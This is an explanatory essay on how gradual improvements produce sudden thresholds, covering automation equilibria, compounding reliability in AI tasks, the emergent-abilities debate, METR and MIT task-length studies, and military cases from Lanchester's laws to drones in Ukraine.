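*The Reverse Big Push* (Banerjee and Wang, 2026) models firms whose decisions to automate affect one another. A firm can use AI and pay for it only when it has customers, or keep a human team that it must pay even when business is slow. The firm earns more from each extra customer with the human team. Workers spend part of their wages at local firms, so when one firm automates, the others lose some business and their own teams become harder to afford. Under some conditions, the economy can settle either with most firms keeping their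 teams or with most firms automating. A firm may then automate mainly because it expects others to do so.

These conditions are narrow. Banerjee and Wang's central example uses the ratio of revenue to payroll in American professional services and rougher assumptions about demand and profit margins. In the example, both outcomes are possible only if automation replaces between 35.9% and 39.2% of a firm's team. Below that range every firm keeps its team, and above it every firm automates. If wages can also fall as firms automate, human teams become cheaper and the range shrinks, in one case to 1.2 percentage points. With stronger effects on demand and larger differences in profit margins, the range is 7.9 points wide.

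Differences between firms make two outcomes even less likely. For both to be possible, each firm that automates must lead, on average, more than one other to do the same over at least part of the range, as in Granovetter's crowd. Suppose automation would replace 37.5% of the team, wages are fixed, and the extra cost of keeping a team is normally distributed across firms. In the central example, two outcomes are possible only if the standard deviation of that cost is below about 1.4% of a full team's payroll. Real firms almost certainly differ by more than that. The loss of local demand could still speed up automation's spread, but on these numbers it would be unlikely to cause a jump by itself.

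### The rise in AI-assisted cyberattacks in autumn 2026

Cybercrime may be a current example of sudden adoption. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The agency said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not novel, and that good security practice would prevent nearly all of the ones it had seen.

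Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). The daily rate rose nearly eightfold, from fewer than 7 to about 52.

The threshold model could explain such a rise without a jump in attackers' abilities. Once an attack takes less time and money, it becomes worth trying on targets that used to offer too little in return. If many attackers had similar costs, a modest fall in the price of AI could have led many of them to start using it at about the same time. But attackers may also have copied one another, as in the Bass model, and the total number of attacks isn't enough to distinguish the two explanations.

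AI's contribution to the Japanese increase is also unclear. Many of the breaches are thought to involve AI, but the regulator's total covers unauthorised access of every kind. The number of reports may differ from the number of attacks, since one breach at a shared supplier can affect many organisations. The threshold explanation implies that the increase should be largest among organisations that were once too small to be worth attacking, so figures on the size of the victims would help to test it.

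## Why can a small gain in reliability make a system suddenly useful?

A cybercriminal can profit from AI that usually fails, because a failed attack costs little. Many other users need every step of a long task to be right. The chance of that can rise from almost zero to 90% when the error rate per step falls by only five percentage points.

### How errors multiply

Suppose a task has n steps, a system gets each step right with probability p, and a single mistake ruins the result. The chance of getting two steps right is p × p, the chance of getting three right is p × p × p, and so on:

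chance of completing the task = p^n

| Success per step | Average mistakes in 100 steps | Chance of completing 100 steps | Length of task completed half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5 | 0.6% | about 13 steps |
| 99% | 1 | 37% | about 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 90% | about 690 steps |

Raising a system's reliability on each step from 95% to 99% removes four-fifths of its mistakes. If a task has 100 steps, mistakes are independent, and any mistake causes failure, this makes the system about 60 times as likely to finish, raising its chance from about 0.6% to 37%.

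A system's chance of completing a long task rises steeply, but without a jump, as its error rate falls. If a system makes mistakes on 2.5% of steps and halves that rate every year, its chance of completing 100 steps without a mistake goes from 8% to 28%, then 53%, then 73%. Going from a 10% to a 90% chance takes about four and a half halvings of the error rate whether the task has a hundred steps or a thousand, so a longer task becomes feasible later but no more abruptly.

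The formula assumes that mistakes are independent and equally likely at every step of every task. Real mistakes tend to cluster in the tasks that are hard for the system. Suppose a system makes no mistakes on half of its 100-step tasks and gets 98% of steps right on the other half. It still gets 99% of steps right on average, but it completes 57% of the tasks instead of 37%.

*Capability Thresholds and Manufacturing Topology* (Fang, Tao and Li, 2026) applies the formula to a production line with 50 robot stations. If each station works 99% of the time, the line completes 60.5% of its cycles without a failure. This rises to 95.1% if each station works 99.9% of the time, and to 99.5% at 99.99%. The line therefore fails about once every 2.5, 20 or 200 cycles, respectively. Fang and colleagues argue that the least reliable line needs people beside it almost constantly, while staff elsewhere could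 look after the most reliable one, so the need for an on-site workforce disappears within a narrow range of station reliability. They have ties to a robotics company and offer no data from factories. The number of people a real line needs would also depend on how long each failure takes to fix.

### Catching mistakes

A system that catches and corrects its own mistakes can succeed far more often than p^n. Suppose it gets 95% of steps right, checks each step, catches 90% of its mistakes and redoes those steps until they pass. About 0.5% of steps then contain an uncaught mistake, and the chance of completing 100 steps correctly rises from 0.6% to 59%. If the check catches 99% of mistakes, the chance is 95%. The system repeats only about one step in twenty, so there is little extra work. These figures assume that the check never rejects good work and that a second attempt is as likely to succeed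 as the first.

If the user can check only the finished result, the system has to repeat the whole task after each failure. For a task of n steps that each succeed with probability p, the average number of attempts is 1 ÷ p^n. For 100 steps, that is 169 attempts at 95% per step, 2.7 at 99% and 1.1 at 99.9%. Raising per-step reliability from 95% to 99% can therefore make the system useful, since 169 attempts are rarely practical but two or three often are.

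Both methods need a check that takes less effort than doing the work. Programmers often have one, because they can run automatic tests on code. Someone choosing a research direction may have to wait years to learn whether the choice was good. The same success rate per step can therefore be enough for long programming tasks and far too low for long research projects.

### The O-ring model

The economist Michael Kremer based a theory of production on this arithmetic in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (1993). The name refers to the rubber seal that failed on the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986 and destroyed it, although thousands of other parts had worked. Leaving out machinery and other capital, the model is

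output = B × n × q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

Here n is the number of workers, each doing one step, and B is output per worker if nobody makes a mistake. Each q is one worker's quality, measured as the share of the product's value that remains after that worker's step. A firm can't make up for one worker's carelessness by hiring a second careless worker.

The value of improving one step depends on the quality of all the others. Suppose a product takes ten steps, and a firm raises the quality of one step from 90% to 100%. If the other nine are at 90%, the finished product keeps 3.9 percentage points more of its value. If the other nine are at 99%, the same improvement adds 9.1 points. Kremer used this effect to explain why highly skilled people tend to work together.

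The model also suggests why a long series of improvements in AI might have little effect until someone fixes the last weak step. Suppose a system gets nine of ten steps right 99% of the time and the tenth only 20% of the time. It completes 18% of tasks, but would complete 87% if the tenth step improved to 95%. A benchmark that averaged the ten steps would rise from 91% to 99%, which would look like the last stage of a long, slow improvement.

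### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers have argued about whether sudden rises in AI test scores reflect sudden gains in ability. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability *emergent* if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. They collected many tasks, including arithmetic, on which scores stayed close to chance as models grew and then rose sharply. Extrapolating from the smaller models' scores would not have predicted the rise.

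*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo, 2023) argues that the scoring often creates the jump. If a test gives credit only for a completely correct sum, one wrong digit makes the whole answer count as wrong. A model that gets 50% of digits right gives a correct five-digit answer 3% of the time. At 70% it does so 17% of the time, and at 90%, 59%. The first 20-point gain in digit accuracy raises the test score by 14 points, and the second raises it by 42.

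Schaeffer and his colleagues tested this by scoring the arithmetic of GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, by how far each answer was from the correct one. The improvement with model size then looked gradual. When they used many more test questions, they found that small models scored above zero even under the strict rule, which the original test had been too short to detect. In BIG-bench, a large collection of tests, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring methods. One required an exact match, and the other gave credit on a multiple-choice question only if the model rated the right option highest. They also made image-recognition systems appear to gain abilities suddenly by choosing a suitable scoring method.

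These results show that scoring can turn smooth progress into an apparent jump, but not that every jump comes from scoring. Schaeffer and his colleagues say that language models may still have emergent abilities. The smooth score is also not always the better one. A clerk who adds up invoices can't use a total with only four of its five digits right. For that clerk, a sudden rise in the share of fully correct totals is a real change, although someone tracking the accuracy of individual digits could have predicted it.

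In METR's recent test of whether AI models can design useful evaluations, for example, its staff considered none of the designs useful. Newsroom America reports that newer models such as Anthropic's Opus 5.5 had nevertheless reached "borderline above the bar" on these tasks, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. A forecaster would learn more about progress from this graded scale than from the share of useful designs, but METR's researchers still had no designs they could use.

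### When users need everything to be right

Whether the all-or-nothing score is the right measure depends mainly on what happens after a mistake. A person who asks AI for a draft letter can correct one bad sentence and keep the rest, so a letter that is 90% right saves most of the work. But if a program transfers money to the wrong account, getting the other details right has no value.

Suppose a correct result saves $100 and an unnoticed mistake costs $900. Using AI then saves money only if it succeeds more than 90% of the time, which requires about 99.9% reliability per step on a 100-step task. If the user can instead check each result for $20 and throw away the failures, AI saves money at any success rate above 20%, or about 98.4% per step. The per-step error rate therefore has to fall another 15-fold before AI is worth using for someone who can't check. Because users differ in whether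 they can check results, adoption across a whole market can be gradual even when each user's threshold is sharp.

Anyone who relies on AI without checking its answers also needs it to be consistent. Suppose two models each answer 95% of questions correctly on a single try. One always fails the same 5% of questions. The other fails at random, with a 5% chance of a mistake on every try. If a user asks each question five times, the first model gets 95% of the questions right all five times, but the second does so for only 77%.

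A user can learn which questions the first model tends to get wrong and avoid asking them, but the second model could get any question wrong. Both models would score about the same on a benchmark that runs each question only once.

### How fast does success fall on longer tasks?

The formula p^n implies that a system will succeed at short tasks and almost always fail at much longer ones. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) gives some support for this. It found that the time a human expert needs for a task strongly predicts whether an AI system will succeed at it, and suggested that AI agents struggle more with stringing actions together than with the individual steps.

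METR's time horizons have since become much longer. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the November update by Kinniment and colleagues found that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling every 3.6 months. Faisal doesn't state the success rate, but METR's headline figures normally use 50%.

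At 80% success the horizon is much shorter. Faisal puts the horizons for internal company work at 16 minutes for OpenAI, after an adjustment, and 9 minutes for Google. Multiplying these by Naam's ratios of benchmark-based to internal horizons, 33 and 41, gives about 9 hours and 6 hours on METR's kind of task. That is roughly a fifth of a working week, although the estimates may not be for exactly the same models.

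The exact lengths are uncertain. METR (2026) acknowledged in January that its tests had relatively few tasks that the newest models could not do. Cotra (2026), a METR employee, notes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. The November update added longer tasks, but most of its human completion times are estimates.

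The trend seems more reliable than the individual figures. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis and found that a systematic error in the human times could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The doubling time could still be off if METR gave harder tasks to stronger people, a possible bias that the analysis couldn't test.

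A much larger study of ordinary office work found a far weaker effect of task length. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, a study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) took more than 6,000 job tasks from a US Department of Labor database. An AI model wrote realistic examples of each task, and 41 models released between June 2023 and August 2025 answered them. People with at least six months' experience in the occupation gave the answers over 60,000 ratings from 1 to 9, without being told that AI had written them. A score of 7 or more meant that a manager would accept the work without edits.

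The models reached that level 60% of the time, and matched or beat an average worker 50% of the time. The success rate was only about 6.6 percentage points lower for tasks ten times as long. Mertens and colleagues call this pattern a *rising tide*, because AI improves at tasks of every length at once. They contrast it with *crashing waves*, in which AI goes quickly from nearly always failing to nearly always succeeding at a narrow set of tasks.

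They fitted the same kind of curve to their own data and to METR's 2025 data:

ln(success rate ÷ failure rate) = a + b × log₁₀(task length)

The more negative b is, the faster success falls. Mertens and colleagues found a b of −0.27 for their own (MIT) tasks and −1.08 for METR's. The table shows what each value implies, with independent steps for comparison. The last column assumes that horizons keep doubling every 2.7 months for the MIT tasks (the rate they found) and every 3.6 months in the other two rows.

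| | Success on a task ten times as long as one with 60% success | Time for success on one task to rise from 10% to 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Independent steps, p^n | 0.6% | 1.3 years |
| METR's tasks | 34% | 4 years |
| MIT's tasks | 53% | 12 years |

Even METR's curve is much flatter than p^n. AI systems may be catching many of their own mistakes, or tasks of the same length may differ so much in difficulty that some long ones are easy. If this estimate combines models of very different ability, the curve for a single model may be steeper. Still, given these numbers, "crashing waves" seems a strong term for METR's results.

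### Why the two studies might disagree

Some of the difference probably comes from the choice of tasks. METR uses mostly software and research tasks, many of which require an agent to work with files and programs. The MIT study excluded such work because each task description had to contain all the necessary information in about 150 words. A person might spend most of a ten-hour task finding information that the AI received at the start. Answers were also limited to 700 words, so a task that would take a person a week did not require a week's worth of output from the AI.

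The subject of the work explains less of the difference. For computer and mathematical occupations, the MIT study found a b of −0.29, close to its overall figure and far from METR's. METR's very short tasks, some of which take seconds, also explain little of it. When Mertens and colleagues left them out, METR's b changed only from −1.08 to −0.99.

Grading could matter more. Many of METR's tasks can be checked by a computer, and a subtle bug means failure. A person reading a 700-word answer may miss a mistake, particularly in a complicated task. If raters also accept some bad answers and reject some good ones roughly at random, the measured curve will be flatter than the true one. Mertens and colleagues think such noise is unlikely to bias their results much. They also calculated that the reported task lengths would have to be wrong by a typical factor of 5.5 to explain the whole gap.

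Mertens and colleagues find differences in the structure of the tasks more convincing. In their model, an answer fails if the AI makes a fatal mistake in any of N critical steps, and N grows with task length T:

N = N₀ × T^γ

If γ is 1, a task ten times as long has ten times as many critical steps. If γ alone explains the gap between the two studies, it is a quarter as large for the MIT tasks as for METR's. So if γ is 1 for METR's tasks, an MIT task ten times as long would have only about 1.8 times as many critical steps. This is plausible for a long report, where one weak paragraph doesn't spoil the others. But the same model also produces a flat curve if the number of steps an AI can complete varies a lot between attempts, so the curve alone doesn't show how the tasks are built.

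Both studies could therefore be right about their own kinds of work. METR's results seem to be the better guide to long projects that an agent carries out alone, and MIT's seem better for short documents that a person reads before using them.

A flat curve makes time horizons hard to interpret, which is another form of the y-axis problem. The horizon for the MIT tasks doubled faster than METR's, but success on a task of any given length rose by only 8 to 10 percentage points a year. In mid-2024 the best models had a horizon of 1.5 hours at 60% success, but the best models' horizon at 80% success never exceeded about five minutes, even in 2025.

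Even if AI improves gradually across many tasks, firms may not adopt it gradually. Mertens and colleagues project success rates of 88 to 97% on most of their tasks by 2030 if progress continues at the recent rate, which they regard as a fast scenario. If firms hand a task to AI only once 90% of the work needs no edits, many tasks of very different lengths could reach that level within a few years of each other. The study gives AI all the information it needs for each task, so firms would still have to supply that information, as well as pay for the change.

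### Handing over several steps at once

A firm doesn't have to wait until AI is almost perfect if someone can check the result. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, model a firm that can give AI several consecutive steps, which they call a *chain*. A person checks only the final output, and the AI repeats the whole chain until it succeeds. The expected cost in working time is

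cost of a chain = time for one check ÷ chance that every step succeeds

In their two-step example, a hard step takes a person 6 units of time, and the easy step after it takes 8. Checking the AI's work on the easy step takes 4 units, whether or not the AI also did the hard step. AI quality, α, ranges from 0 to 1. The AI succeeds at the easy step with probability α and at the hard step with probability α^11, so it completes both with probability α^12.

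| AI quality | Cheapest arrangement | Expected working time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | A person does both steps | 14 |
| 0.7 | AI does the easy step | 11.7 |
| 0.9 | AI does the easy step | 10.4 |
| 0.95 | AI does both steps, with one check | 7.4 |
| 1 | AI does both steps, with one check | 4 |

The arrangement that takes the least time changes at an AI quality of 0.5 and again at about 0.92. Demirer and colleagues call these values *reorganisation thresholds*. The total time doesn't jump at either threshold, but the time saved by further improvement does. A small gain in quality just above 0.92 saves almost 30 times as much time as one just below, because it makes mistakes less likely across work with twelve times the total difficulty. The hard step also passes from the person to the AI all at once.

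This happens while the AI is still unreliable. At the second threshold, it gets the hard step right about 42% of the time and completes both steps 39% of the time. If the hard step stood alone, having a person do it would take less work than using the AI. The firm gives it to the AI anyway because including it in the chain avoids 6 units of human work and needs no additional check. This result assumes that the check catches every failure and that the AI's repeated attempts cost nothing.

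The order of the steps matters too. In another example, a job has two steps that suit AI fairly well and two that don't. If the two kinds alternate, the fastest choice is to use no AI, and the job takes 28 units of time. If the two suitable steps are adjacent, the firm chains them and the total falls to about 24.

Demirer and colleagues looked for this pattern by combining data on how people use Anthropic's AI with descriptions of the order of steps in business processes and occupations. Steps done by AI came in consecutive runs more often than would be expected by chance. AI was also more likely to do similar steps in workflows where it did the neighbouring ones. General enthusiasm for AI in some kinds of work could explain part of this pattern. But among jobs with the same number of steps suited to AI, those where the suitable steps were scattered used AI for a smaller share of their steps.

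## How do gradual improvements in weapons produce sudden victories?

Battles also have thresholds. An army's losses may rise steadily for hours, but its line either holds or breaks, and if it breaks, the enemy can capture the army's guns, supplies and fleeing soldiers within a day. Whether the line holds depends partly on weapons and *doctrine*, the methods of fighting that an army teaches its soldiers. Doctrine and organisation complement a new weapon, much as a new factory layout complemented electric motors.

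### Lanchester's square law

The British engineer Frederick Lanchester published a simple model of battle in *Aircraft in Warfare* (1916). Let A and B be the number of soldiers each side has left, and let a and b be the number of enemies that one soldier on each side puts out of action per hour. Then

B's losses per hour = a × A

A's losses per hour = b × B

Therefore, aA² − bB² stays constant during the battle. Because the numbers of soldiers are squared, a side outnumbered two to one needs soldiers four times as effective to fight evenly.

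Suppose both sides start with 1,000 soldiers and side A is 20% more effective. When B has nobody left, A still has

√(1,000² − 1,000² ÷ 1.2) ≈ 408 soldiers

Real armies usually retreat long before that, so the last column of the table assumes that B gives up after losing 300.

| A's edge in effectiveness | A's survivors if B fights to the last soldier | A's losses when B has lost 300 |
|---|---|---|
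| 1% | 100 | 296 |
| 5% | 218 | 283 |
| 20% | 408 | 242 |
| 50% | 577 | 188 |

The first 1% advantage in weapon effectiveness leaves the winner with 100 survivors, while going from 20% to 50% adds only 169. A side that slowly improves its weapons from slightly worse to slightly better than the enemy's therefore goes from certain defeat to certain victory. If armies retreat at 30% losses, the side with slightly worse weapons gives up the battlefield even though both sides have had almost the same casualties by then.

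The law assumes that every soldier can hit every enemy, switches to a new target at once and stays equally effective throughout. It also leaves out reinforcements, cover and fear. If soldiers fight one-on-one, Lanchester's linear law applies, and the side with the 20% edge has 167 survivors.

These laws fit real battles poorly. J. H. Engel found in 1954 that the square law matched American losses on Iwo Jima in 1945, but he had no daily figures for the Japanese. Thomas Lucas and Turker Turkes had daily figures for both sides at Kursk in 1943 and in the Ardennes in 1944–45. In *Fitting Lanchester Equations to the Battles of Kursk and Ardennes* (2004), they report that neither the square law nor the linear law fitted particularly well, and no version with constant effectiveness did much better. The poor fit is unsurprising if effectiveness depends on whether soldiers are hidden or exposed,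 and warned or surprised.

### The needle gun in 1866

By 1836, the Prussian gunmaker Johann Nikolaus von Dreyse had a rifle that loaded from the breech, the rear end of the barrel. Prussia ordered 60,000 of them in December 1840, according to Military History Denmark's *The Dreyse rifle*. Prussia's entire infantry had the weapon by the time it fought Austria in 1866, according to War History Online's *Dreyse Needle-Gun*. The rifles' rate of fire was no longer new by then, so the main novelty was the size of the army that had them.

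The needle gun, as soldiers called it, was worse than the Austrian Lorenz rifle in some ways. Porter puts its effective range at 600 metres at best, against 1,000 for the Lorenz, and hot gas leaking from the breech burned soldiers' faces. But it could fire up to five times as fast as a rifle loaded from the muzzle, and a soldier could reload it lying down.

After losing to France in 1859, the Austrian army relied on massed bayonet charges. These worked against Denmark in 1864 but gave the Prussians ideal targets. *The Austrian Army in the War of 1859* explains that Prussian rifle fire made any such charge over open ground hopeless. Suppose 800 men take three minutes to reach 500 defenders, who hit someone with 4% of their shots. If each defender fires once a minute, they hit 60 men and the charge probably succeeds, but at five shots a minute they hit 300 and it probably fails.

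At Königgrätz, the decisive battle, the Austrians lost 10,000 men and 276 officers in twenty minutes, according to the history blog Unusual Historicals (2008). The rifle was only one reason. The Prussian General Staff, a permanent body of officers who planned wars in peacetime, had also brought separate armies towards the battlefield, and one of them arrived on the Austrian flank that afternoon. The Austrians did have better artillery.

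Prussia's lead in rifles did not last. Weapons and Warfare reports that within days of Königgrätz, every army in Europe was rushing to buy breech-loaders, many of them better than Prussia's. When Prussia fought France in 1870, the French had the better rifle and still lost. Other countries also copied Prussia's General Staff, but the original had more power than any of the copies and kept its advantage for longer. The rifle therefore probably explains only part of the victory in 1866.

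### France in 1940

Germany attacked in the west on 10 May 1940. Its tanks crossed the river Meuse at Sedan within four days and reached the English Channel on 20 May, cutting off the best Allied armies in Belgium. France signed an armistice on 22 June.

The Germans had no lead in tanks that would explain their sudden victory over France. France had more than 3,200 tanks and Germany about 2,400, according to *The Chieftain's Hatch*, a history column from the games company behind World of Tanks. Under Lanchester's square law, each German tank would have had to be 78% more effective than a French one to make the fight even. Many French tanks had thicker armour and larger guns, while Germany still relied heavily on obsolete light models. According to HistoryNet, only 16 of the 135 German divisions were mechanised, and the rest moved on foot and with horses.

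German tanks had radios, which let a commander redirect them during a battle. Quarterly Review's *Victory in the West 1940* stresses that the tank general Heinz Guderian had ordered that tanks carry radios, and that the French had too few. A German panzer division also combined tanks with infantry, artillery and engineers who trained together, a practice known as *combined arms*. France had some armoured divisions but spread many of its tanks among the infantry.

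German officers learned to work towards a goal without waiting for detailed orders. French doctrine called for a "methodical battle", in which infantry and artillery advanced in planned stages under central control. This could work well when the fighting moved slowly, but orders often arrived after the situation had changed.

These advantages mattered most where the Germans concentrated them. Seven of their ten panzer divisions went through the Ardennes, a hilly forest that the French expected to slow an attacker, and came out opposite some of the weakest French divisions. Total tank numbers are therefore a poor measure of the odds at Sedan.

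*The Blitzkrieg Legend* (Frieser, 2013), first published in 1995 as Germany's official history of this campaign, rejects the popular view that it was a *Blitzkrieg*, or lightning war, the planned result of a new kind of mechanised warfare. Germany's leaders expected battles lasting years, as in the First World War, and planned their economy accordingly. The historian Adam Tooze also calls the popular account a myth in Laurence Rees's interview *Germany's new form of war*.

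Frieser doesn't think France was bound to lose, and several important events could easily have gone differently. In January 1940 a German aircraft carrying invasion plans came down in Belgium, which helped persuade Hitler to change the plan. The French commander, Maurice Gamelin, then sent some of his best troops far into Belgium and the Netherlands. HistoryNet's *The Blitzkrieg Legend* describes that advance as brilliant manoeuvring that helped the Germans. The advance also left few reserves behind Sedan. On the German side, Guderian turned west on 14 May, before his superiors were ready. He pulled the rest of the army after him, and the High Command briefly lost control of the battle.

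The historian Lloyd Clark concludes that Germany's 1940 plan to invade France could easily have failed if the Allies had been slightly less inept or the Germans less lucky. Radios and training probably gave Germany an advantage whether the war was fast or slow. Whether that advantage led to victory in six weeks or to a long struggle depended on a few days at the Meuse, and nobody could have predicted the outcome from each side's equipment.

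### The Gulf War of 1991

In *Military Power* (2004), the political scientist Stephen Biddle explains victory mainly by *force employment*, meaning how an army uses the soldiers and weapons it has. By 1918, he argues, European armies had developed a "modern system" for surviving heavy fire. Soldiers spread out, use cover and move in small groups while others fire to keep the enemy's heads down, and defenders hold reserves well behind the front. In his view, more powerful weapons do far more damage to armies that don't use this system than to those that do.

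Biddle had developed part of this argument from the 1991 war in which an American-led coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait. The Coalition lost 240 of its 795,000 troops, fewer than one in 3,000. Biddle (1996) calculates in *Victory Misunderstood* that this loss rate was less than a tenth of Israel's in the Six-Day War of 1967 and less than a twentieth of Germany's in its invasions of 1939–40. The best published forecast of casualties was three times too high, and some official forecasts were reportedly more than 200 times too high.

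Advanced technology alone does not seem to explain the victory, although many people credited it, especially the six weeks of bombing before the ground attack. About 2,000 Iraqi tanks survived the bombing, and the elite Republican Guard lost under a quarter of its tanks to it. Some of the surviving units fought back. The US Marines also lost fewer of their 1960s tanks than the Army lost of its new M1A1s.

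The Iraqis made serious mistakes as well. They put tanks behind piles of loose sand, which showed where the tanks were and could not stop shells, and their forward observers failed to warn of attacks. At the battle of 73 Easting, three American cavalry troops attacked a Republican Guard brigade in a sandstorm. The Americans destroyed 113 armoured vehicles and lost one to Iraqi fire.

The Institute for Defense Analyses and the US Army reconstructed this battle on a computer and then changed the conditions. In the simulation, the Americans had thermal sights that let them see through the sand, and their control of the air had led many Iraqi crews to leave their vehicles for shelters.

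| Iraqi mistakes | American advantages | American vehicles lost |
|---|---|---|
| Poor positions and no warning | Sights and air control | 2 |
| Poor positions only | Sights and air control | about 2 |
| No warning only | Sights and air control | 5 |
| None | Sights and air control | almost 50 |
| Poor positions and no warning | Air control only | 16 |
| Poor positions only | Air control only | 39 |
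| Poor positions and no warning | Neither | 40 |

As in the O-ring model, correcting one Iraqi mistake barely changed the result, but correcting both raised American losses about 25-fold, to more than 70% of the force. American skill also mattered. When the simulated American attackers arrived strung out instead of in a tight formation, they lost more than 25 vehicles even though the Iraqis still made both mistakes.

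Biddle concludes that better technology widens the gap between skilled and unskilled armies but changes little in battles between equally skilled ones. Gradual improvements in weapons could therefore lead to a sudden rout when a skilled army fights a less skilled one, because the better weapons have made the weaker army's mistakes fatal.

*Commentary on "Victory Misunderstood"* (Biddle, 1997) answers several analysts who disagreed with Biddle. Daryl Press argued that either technology or skill alone would have been enough for a one-sided victory. As evidence for technology, he cited a battle at Wadi Al Batin where Iraqi tanks hit American M1s at close range without penetrating their armour. Biddle replies that the Iraqis did destroy four M1s there by hitting the thinner side and rear armour, and that at least 76 Iraqi tanks scored no more than 11 hits. Press may be right that the Coalition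 would have won easily with older tanks, but Biddle is explaining its low losses, and he is right that it would have lost many more people.

Thomas Keaney gave most of the credit to air power. Thomas Mahnken and Barry Watts credited "situation awareness", meaning that the Coalition knew far better where everyone was, and they objected that Biddle relied too much on a simulation of one short battle. Biddle replied that the simulation takes up only eight of his article's forty pages. He also cited hundreds of exercises in the Mojave Desert, in which a skilled American unit playing the enemy with simulated Soviet-type tanks almost always beat visiting units with M1A1s. But the skilled unit had the advantage of fighting on familiar ground.

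The simulation is most questionable in the case with no Iraqi mistakes, because it gave the Iraqis American-level skill in everything except the deliberately added mistakes. It suggests that the same American equipment could produce very different results against a much better army, but it doesn't show that the Iraqis would have destroyed 50 American vehicles just by digging proper holes and posting better lookouts.

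### What an innovation costs to adopt

If methods matter so much, a losing army has good reason to copy the winner's. Michael Horowitz, another political scientist, explains in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) why this copying is sometimes quick and sometimes very slow. He separates the money an innovation requires from how much an armed force has to change its structure, training and careers to adopt it. Money is less of an obstacle if each unit is cheap or civilian industry already makes the parts. Change is easier for organisations that are young, experiment a lot and don't define their purpose by one way of fighting.

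Aircraft carriers required both a great deal of money and extensive reorganisation. Britain built the first ones, but the United States and Japan went further in reorganising their navies around them, and few other countries tried. Suicide bombing costs very little, yet Horowitz finds that older groups with established methods, such as the Provisional IRA, did not adopt it, while newer ones such as al-Qaeda did. Nuclear weapons, by contrast, required a great deal of money but less reorganisation.

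Horowitz expects innovations that require major organisational change to upset the balance of power most, because established powers may be unable to adopt them even when they can afford to. The Prussian cases fit this fairly well. France could buy a better rifle within four years but could not build an equally good general staff in that time. The difficulty of reorganising is harder to measure in advance than price, though, and analysts can easily assume it was high whenever an army failed to adapt.

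### Drones in Ukraine

Small drones cost little and use many civilian parts, so Horowitz's theory suggests that money would not slow their spread. Both sides adopted them on a huge scale in the war that began with Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. In *The New Revolution in Military Affairs*, Zagorodnyuk (2026) reports that Ukraine made and used 4 million drones in 2025. Its drone units have 20% of the personnel and cause over 80% of enemy casualties.

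The front nevertheless moves far more slowly than it did in 2022. The table combines figures from two reports by the American think tank CSIS, *Russian Blood and Treasure* (2026) and *Russia's Battlefield Woes in Ukraine*.

| Offensive | Average advance (metres a day) |
|---|---|
| Opening phases of the war, 2022 | about 3,000 to over 7,000 |
| Kursk–Oboyan, 1943 | 3,220 |
| Towards Sloviansk, December 2025 to June 2026 | 90 |
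| The Somme, 1916 | 80 |
| Towards Pokrovsk, February 2024 to January 2026 | 70 |
| Towards Kostiantynivka, August 2025 to June 2026 | 50 |

Lanchester's model suggests one reason. If both sides' soldiers become twice as effective, the battle ends in half the time, but the same side wins with the same number of survivors. Drones also seem to help defenders more, because attackers have to leave cover and move. CSIS describes a "kill zone" 20 to 40 kilometres wide in which drones make movement difficult, so neither army can safely gather enough troops and vehicles to break through. But mines, fortifications and artillery also make breakthroughs harder, and defenders have had the advantage since 2023, so a comparison with the fast advances of 2022 is a poor test of what drones alone changed.

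The most successful recent attacks have been small. According to RFE/RL's *Ukraine's Quiet Counteroffensive* (2026), Ukraine retook 277 square kilometres in Operation Vivaldi. That was about 0.2% of the territory Russia held. Ukrainian commanders say preparations began in May, and Ukraine took the ground quickly in the autumn after months of attacks on Russian supplies. Soldiers credit a new tactic that they won't describe. Meduza's *Why neither Russia nor Ukraine can turn the tide of the war* (2026) finds, judging by published videos, that Ukrainian forces advanced 10 to 15 kilometres, with a pace and methods like those of other operations.

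Analysts disagree about whether drones have revolutionised warfare. Zagorodnyuk says they have, because established methods such as rapid manoeuvre under friendly aircraft no longer work reliably. Mandle (2026) disagrees, because drones have not fundamentally changed strategic outcomes. They can both be right, since weapons that transform how soldiers fight may still leave neither side able to win. People have also often declared military revolutions prematurely. The Marine Corps Association's *What Military Revolution?* repeats Biddle's list of six such cases, including dynamite, the machine gun and the atomic bomb.

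Casualty rates have changed more than territorial control. CSIS estimates that Russia lost two or three soldiers for each Ukrainian loss during much of the war, but nearly eight in the first half of 2026, largely because of drones. Euromaidan Press' *ISW* (2026) gives Russian casualties per square kilometre captured as 68 in June 2025 and about 1,298 a year later. These estimates come from organisations sympathetic to Ukraine, and casualties per square kilometre rise steeply whenever an advance stalls.

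Such losses could eventually break the stalemate. In *Ukraine Straddles Diverging Fronts*, published in November 2026 by the British think tank RUSI, Jack Watling estimates Russian casualties at more than 35,000 a month and expects the army to shrink this year for the first time since 2022. CSIS estimates recruitment at about 27,000 a month. The difference of 8,000 overstates how fast the army is shrinking, because some of the wounded return to duty.

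Watling thinks that Russian forces should be vulnerable in the spring, but that Ukraine needs more reserves and better coordination between its ground and drone units to take advantage. *The Ground War Slowed. It Did Not Turn* (Jomini of the West, 2026) reports that Russian ground attacks fell to their lowest daily rate in five weeks in the last week of November, yet Ukraine gained no territory. Casualty and recruitment figures can show that an army is getting weaker, but not how small it can become before its line breaks.

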